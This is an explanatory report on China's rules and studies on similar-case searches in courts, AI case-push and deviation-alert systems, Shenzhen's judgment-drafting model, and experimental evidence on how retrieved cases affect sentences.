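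The SPC's rules do not support the claim either. The 2020 Guidance does not require judges to use AI, even when a search is compulsory. The opinions of December 2022, issued about five months after the press reports, expressly allow users to decline it. The claim may have come from someone confusing two real duties, since judges must report on compulsory searches and, in some courts, explain a draft that triggers an alert. In both cases the explanation concerns earlier judgments, so a judge who ignores the software but follows the earlier cases has nothing to explain.

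### From finding cases to drafting reasons

Newer systems use large language models, which can write as well as search. The best known is in Shenzhen, where the intermediate court began developing one with a technology company in 2023 and assigned 11 judges to the project full-time. The system went into use on 28 June 2024. Yicai reports that the developers trained the model on statutes, judicial interpretations, judgments and legal scholarship, and that the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026.

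The system summarises the facts, identifies the disputed points and suggests questions for the hearing. Its main function is to draft the reasoning of the judgment. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, then the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This fixed order ensures that a person makes the first decision, as the 2022 opinions require.

It also creates a risk that a list of similar cases does not. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers in Shenzhen, told Yicai that a model that always builds a good argument for the judge's first view may strengthen a mistaken one. A search, by contrast, might turn up a case that contradicts that view. Liu says there is not yet enough evidence for this worry, and on the whole expects large benefits and small risks.

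Liu is less concerned about invented sources, because the system retrieves real legal texts and, he says, Chinese judgments cannot include past cases in their reasoning. This holds for statutes, but judges can give guiding and reference cases as reasons, so a model can still cite the wrong case or misdescribe the right one.

Shenzhen's judges handled 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to court figures in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). The court credits the system for the increase, but the figures do not separate its effect from changes in the number or kind of cases, or show whether the judgments were better.

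The SPC has since added Shenzhen's functions to its national case-handling platform, which Yicai reported was being tested in 23 courts before a general roll-out. The SPC's president, Zhang Jun, warned in his March 2026 report to the legislature that reliance on algorithms could compromise fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

On 20 November 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) reported in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* that it was testing an application, built on its own large model, in some intermediate and primary courts, and drafting opinions to regulate AI-assisted adjudication. At two meetings on the draft, one participant argued that the application would make the law more uniform because it includes the People's Court Case Database. If so, judges would receive similar cases through a general assistant and might no longer need a separate case-push system.

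The participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must not pursue speed for its own sake. They also wanted court presidents and division heads to carry out their duty to supervise. Some asked for a separate chapter on prohibited uses and for ethical tests before a system goes into operation. There was also a suggestion to distinguish generative AI from "big data" AI and state which the opinions cover. That distinction may determine whether the opinions cover deviation alerts, since comparing a sentence with past ones requires no generated text.

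The draft was still open for comment when Legal Daily's *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作* (2026) covered the meetings on 23 November. The SPC had not published a final version by early December, so the 2022 opinions remain its main rules on AI in the courts.

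## What studies show about use and effects

Outsiders cannot read the search reports in court files, so researchers have looked for the reports' effects in published judgments, experiments and judges' accounts of their work. Xu's study of more than 10,000 judgments is the broadest.

### What published judgments show

Between November 2021 and January 2022, Xu searched China Judgments Online for judgments from any date that used the term for similar-case search. This search returned 5,311 judgments, of which 4,945 were relevant. In the same period, Xu also searched for judgments from 2019 to 2021 that used the terms for guiding cases.

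Many of these repeated one another. An appeal judgment usually copies the parties' arguments from the first trial, so a single request for a search can appear in two or three judgments. Courts also issue batches of near-identical judgments against the same defendant. Xu counts 92 such judgments against one property developer in Dalian as a single case. Merging the repeats left 2,883 unique cases.

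| What the court did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied similar cases | 171 | 5.9% |
| Searched and found no similar case | 7 | 0.2% |
| Searched but did not apply the similar cases | 79 | 2.7% |
| Answered a party's similar cases but did not apply them | 168 | 5.8% |
| Gave no response to a party's similar cases or request for a search | 2,458 | 85.3% |

For guiding cases, courts gave no response in 524 of 806 unique cases (65%). This is harder to excuse, because when a party cites a guiding case, the court must respond in its judgment. This percentage and the one for similar-case requests both understate how often parties go unanswered, since the totals include cases in which the courts raised the matter themselves. When a party raised it, courts did not respond to 84% of guiding-case citations and 94% of similar-case requests.

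According to Xu, an intermediate court in Gansu province held in 2021 that the absence of similar cases from a judgment does not prove that the judges didn't search for any. A court may have answered the party orally instead of in the judgment.

Judges may also rely on a case they never mention. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave 48 Chinese judges an invented appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge had up to an hour with the legal materials, which included one of three earlier decisions, assigned at random. Of the judges who received a decision strongly favourable to the defendant, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the two weaker decisions. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the earlier decision in their written reasons. The sample was small, and because the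 law was foreign to the judges, they may have relied on the earlier decision more than they would in a Chinese case.

Xu sees the 15% of cases with some response as a real change, because no rule called for judges to discuss ordinary similar cases in their judgments. Courts openly discussed such cases or searches in 425 cases over 17 months, compared with 271 cases over three years for guiding cases.

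These counts depend on an incomplete database. According to Xu, China Judgments Online held at most about 70% of judgments in certain years or regions, and from around 2021 the share fell below 10% in some fields, such as suits against the government. Courts uploaded only 854 administrative judgments in one year, according to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*. The missing judgments may well differ from the published ones, since scholars have found political reasons for some of the gaps. The study also stops at the end of 2021, before the People's Court Case Database and its stricter rule on responses were introduced.

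### Do guiding cases bind?

Many English-language studies describe guiding cases as "de facto binding", meaning that no statute obliges a judge to follow them, but a judge who ignores one risks reversal on appeal. Hu Yunteng, who headed the SPC's Research Office when the court set up the system, also considers them binding in this sense. So does Guo Feng, a former SPC judge quoted in Supreme People's Court Monitor.

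Xu found no appeal in which the court expressly overturned a judgment because the lower court had failed to follow a guiding case or had misapplied one. Appeal courts often ignore guiding cases themselves. Of the 524 cases without a response, 355 were appeals, and the SPC was among the courts that did not respond. One appeal court called a lower court's failure to respond a "minor defect" that did not affect the decision. In a couple of other cases, the appeal court ordered a new trial because the lower court had not responded, but the lower court remained free to reject the guiding case.

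Xu reread two judgments that an earlier scholar had offered as evidence that guiding cases have binding force. In one, the claimant wanted 21,000 yuan and cited a guiding case on appeal. The appeal court raised the award from 3,000 to 5,000 yuan without mentioning the guiding case. In the other, the appeal court thought the lower court should not have used a guiding case but did not change the result.

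Failure to follow a guiding case is not among the grounds that legislation lists for overturning a judgment on appeal. It might count as a wrong application of the law, but Chinese scholars disagree on whether guiding cases are law. Xu reports that even Hu expected such an appeal to succeed only where the judge gave no reasons, the result differed starkly from the guiding case, and the injustice was obvious.

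This evidence counts strongly against the theory as its supporters usually state it, because that version requires at least some reversals. It counts less against the idea that guiding cases put pressure on judges, since an appeal court could reverse a judgment because of a guiding case but cite only the statute, and nobody outside the court would know. The pressure may also come before the judgment. Yuan, who interned in three courts between 2018 and 2022, writes that the judges' meeting and the adjudication committee are very cautious about letting a panel distinguish a guiding case.

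Even if such caution is general, judges still decline to follow guiding cases. Courts followed the guiding case in 24 of the 98 cases in which they responded to a party's citation. When they declined, their whole explanation was often a single sentence saying that the facts were different.

Judges seem to use guiding cases mainly as templates for disputes that match them closely. The most frequently used is Guiding Case 24, in which a car struck a pedestrian with osteoporosis. The condition had contributed 25% to the injuries, but the insurer still had to pay in full. Chinese judges have mostly limited the case to traffic accidents, and often to compulsory insurance, whereas a common-law court might have drawn from it a general rule that wrongdoers are fully liable even when a victim's frailty worsens the injury. One court refused to apply it to an eye injury caused by a child playing with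 a twig.

Xu found that some appeal courts sometimes sent cases back for a new trial because the lower court had not searched for similar cases, and that they were blunter about this than about guiding cases. A lower court can therefore face more trouble for not searching for similar cases than for not following them.

### Searches that settle facts

Xu found Chinese judges using similar-case searches to settle questions of fact as well as questions of law, whereas lawyers elsewhere use earlier cases for questions of law. One judge searched for the usual daily compensation for the loss of use of a lorry in the same city, and explained that this saved the parties the cost of proving the amount.

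Other uses are more contentious. In a dispute over a married couple's debt, the court considered facts and the wife's statements from two cases that another court had decided six months earlier. It is unclear whether the creditor knew about those cases. Courts also look up how many claims a shopper has brought before, to decide whether the person is an ordinary consumer or someone who buys defective goods for the compensation. When one shopper complained that this breached their privacy, the appeal court replied that the lower court was only doing its job.

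No SPC rule addresses whether judges may use similar cases in this way. A going rate for lorries is fairly harmless, and a party can dispute it. But the judgments Xu read almost never identify the similar cases the judges used, so a party may not be able to check where a damaging fact came from or whether it was true.

### Do retrieved cases change decisions?

Two experiments tested whether earlier cases affect criminal sentences. *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China* (Chen and Li, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of 407 judges from 19 courts about a woman who had killed her abusive boyfriend after living with him for three months. SPC guidance allows a lighter sentence for victims of "long-term" abuse. The researchers told about half of the judges, chosen at random, that a Henan court had been lenient in a similar case where the couple had lived together for two months.

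Of the judges who heard about the Henan case, 79% thought the leniency rule applied, compared with 71% of the others. But the judges who heard about it did not give measurably shorter sentences. Law students reacted to the case in much the same way as the judges, so the result is unlikely to come from a respect for other courts that judges learn on the job. Chen and Li suggest that it may partly come from anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a figure one has just seen, since three months looks longer next to two.

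*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested something closer to what a judge sees on a screen. The researchers recruited 94 law students who held or were studying for a higher degree in criminal law, most of whom had passed the national judicial exam, and dropped five who finished too quickly. The participants sentenced the defendants in four real cases from LeCaRDv2, the test set of criminal judgments. For each case, they received the facts, the relevant law and six earlier cases. The researchers varied the six cases at random, so that some lists leaned towards light sentences, some towards harsh ones, and some were mixed.

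| Crime | Average sentence with light list (months) | With mixed list | With harsh list | Original court's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 | 42 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 39 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 | 156 |

For robbery, rape and murder, participants with the harsh list gave significantly longer sentences than those with the mixed list. The difference was more than two years for murder. Light lists had no significant effect compared with mixed ones. The rape result is the least secure because it only just reaches significance and was one of 12 comparisons.

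The injury case shows that a harsh list can also lead people to choose lighter penalties. Ten participants chose supervision or short detention, the lightest penalties available, and none of them had seen the light list. In interviews, all ten said the earlier cases had influenced them. Some had reasoned that the defendant was much less blameworthy than offenders who had received under a year in prison, and so deserved a milder penalty.

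This experiment found an effect on sentence length where Chen and Li did not, perhaps because its participants saw six cases with actual sentences, while the judges in 2015 heard only that another court had been lenient. Wang and colleagues point out that most law students have no practical experience of sentencing. A judge would also have to consider colleagues on the panel and local sentencing policy, which might weaken the effect of a list. Being influenced by a list is not necessarily a mistake, since the harsh list in the rape and murder cases brought participants closer to the real court's sentence. Still, a case-push system that tends to pick severe cases could raise sentences without anyone intending it, and the same could happen when a judge finds those cases by keyword.

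### Have sentences become more consistent?

There is little evidence on whether courts now treat similar cases alike. Chen (2024), in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?*, used software to measure how similar 523 Chinese judgments were in their facts, reasoning and sentences. Cases with similar facts tended to have similar reasoning, but the similarity of two cases was not significantly linked to the difference between their sentences. Chen concludes that the courts have not yet achieved consistency, but this conclusion depends heavily on how the software measures similarity, which can miss legally important details.

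In a University of Chicago dissertation, Peng studied a narrower question and reached a more hopeful result. Using every intentional injury judgment from one court between 2012 and 2017, Peng found that sentences became more consistent and less severe after the court began publishing its judgments in bulk. One court cannot represent all 3,500, and something else may have changed there in the same years. But if publication was the cause, it improved consistency before there was any national duty to search. Neither study compares sentences before and after July 2020, which a test of the Guidance would require.

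### What people inside the courts report

Yuan describes how courts search for similar cases in practice. The judge's assistant usually does the search, and an intern may do the first round. At the SPC's Third Circuit Court in 2018, Yuan saw an assistant rebut an opposing decision point by point in an internal report. More often, the list of similar cases reproduced the reasoning from those cases without explaining how it applied, and readers struggled to see the connection.

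Yuan, an intern, tried the Shanghai courts' case-push system a few times and found it of little help. It often produced too few cases or inaccurate results, and it ran only on certain computers connected to the court's internal network. Yuan found commercial databases easier to use. This is one person's experience up to 2022, and newer systems may be better.

Zhu and Hong (2024), one of whom works at a district court in Shanghai, warn in *The Practical Path of the Similar Judicial Case Retrieval Mechanism* that strict and cumbersome search rules could turn the search into a formality. They want courts to require searches only in cases where legal rules are missing or unclear, and to use a more uniform search report.

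In 2024, Finder asked a small group of judges about the People's Court Case Database, which had opened ten months earlier and was meant to give judges better material. All were highly experienced and worked in major cities, and Finder calls the sample unscientific. Every judge planned to use the database, because the rules require it and because it helped with similar cases. Several complained that it held too few cases in any one area of law for a proper comparison. One found access inconvenient. Another said the summaries left out too many facts, as well as the party names and case numbers needed to trace the original judgment. None of the judges had commented on the database while it was still a draft. Judges in small rural courts, who may have more need of ready-made answers, might see it differently.

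### Fairness, error control or conformity?

The courts defend the system on grounds of fairness, arguing that if two people have done the same thing under the same law, the result should not depend on which judge hears the case. SPC judges Liu Shude and Hu Jixian, whose article China Justice Observer summarises, point to public complaints about "different judgments for the same case" and to laws that are too general or out of date to prevent them. The SPC's 2021 Measures also say that applying the law uniformly makes the courts more credible.

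The moral argument is good and needs no statistics, but it assumes that the search finds cases that are really similar and that the courts decided them correctly. The claim about credibility, however, needs evidence that the public has noticed an improvement.

Clarke doubts that the system has much to do with precedent. One reason is the preference for recent cases. Another is that court staff put so much work into finding similar cases while the parties' lawyers contribute so little. A court could let the lawyers search at their clients' expense and then check the results. Clarke takes the failure to do this as a sign that courts do not welcome lawyers' input, because they are mainly concerned with running their own operations smoothly.

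Yuan accepts much of this but puts part of the blame on lawyers. Few of them know how to use cases, because law schools teach mostly theory through lectures. Chinese judges also control the proceedings more than common-law judges do, and have so often ignored lawyers' research that lawyers see little point in doing it. Clarke bases his argument on the rules and Yuan's description, while Yuan draws on three internships and a legal education. Xu's counts partly support both. Parties raised similar cases or asked for a search in 2,626 cases in 17 months, very few for courts that resolve tens of millions of cases a year, and the courts answered few of them in writing.

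In the University of Cologne's March 2026 account, Jiajun Luo argues that compulsory searches and deviation alerts together discourage judges from reasoning independently. Luo says judges start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for cases to justify it, and that appeals become pointless because the decision already carries the algorithm's authority. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in Jiangsu described "multiple-choice justice", though they were talking about a platform that drafts judgments.

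Luo draws on fieldwork and documents but does not say how many judges or courts the fieldwork covered, so it is hard to tell how common these experiences are. Luo also treats the search duty as a duty to consult cases selected by an algorithm, but the 2020 Guidance does not impose that duty. Luo's argument is most convincing about the stricter alerts, which make a judge justify a draft to court leaders. The sentencing experiment also lends it some support, since participants moved towards harsh cases without any alert or pressure from a superior.

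Judges sometimes depart from the similar cases they find. Xu counted 250 cases in which the court either applied or declined to apply the similar cases from a search. The court declined in 79 of them, nearly a third. The true share may be lower, because judges who depart have more reason to explain themselves. These judgments date from 2021 or earlier, before the newer drafting systems that Luo describes.
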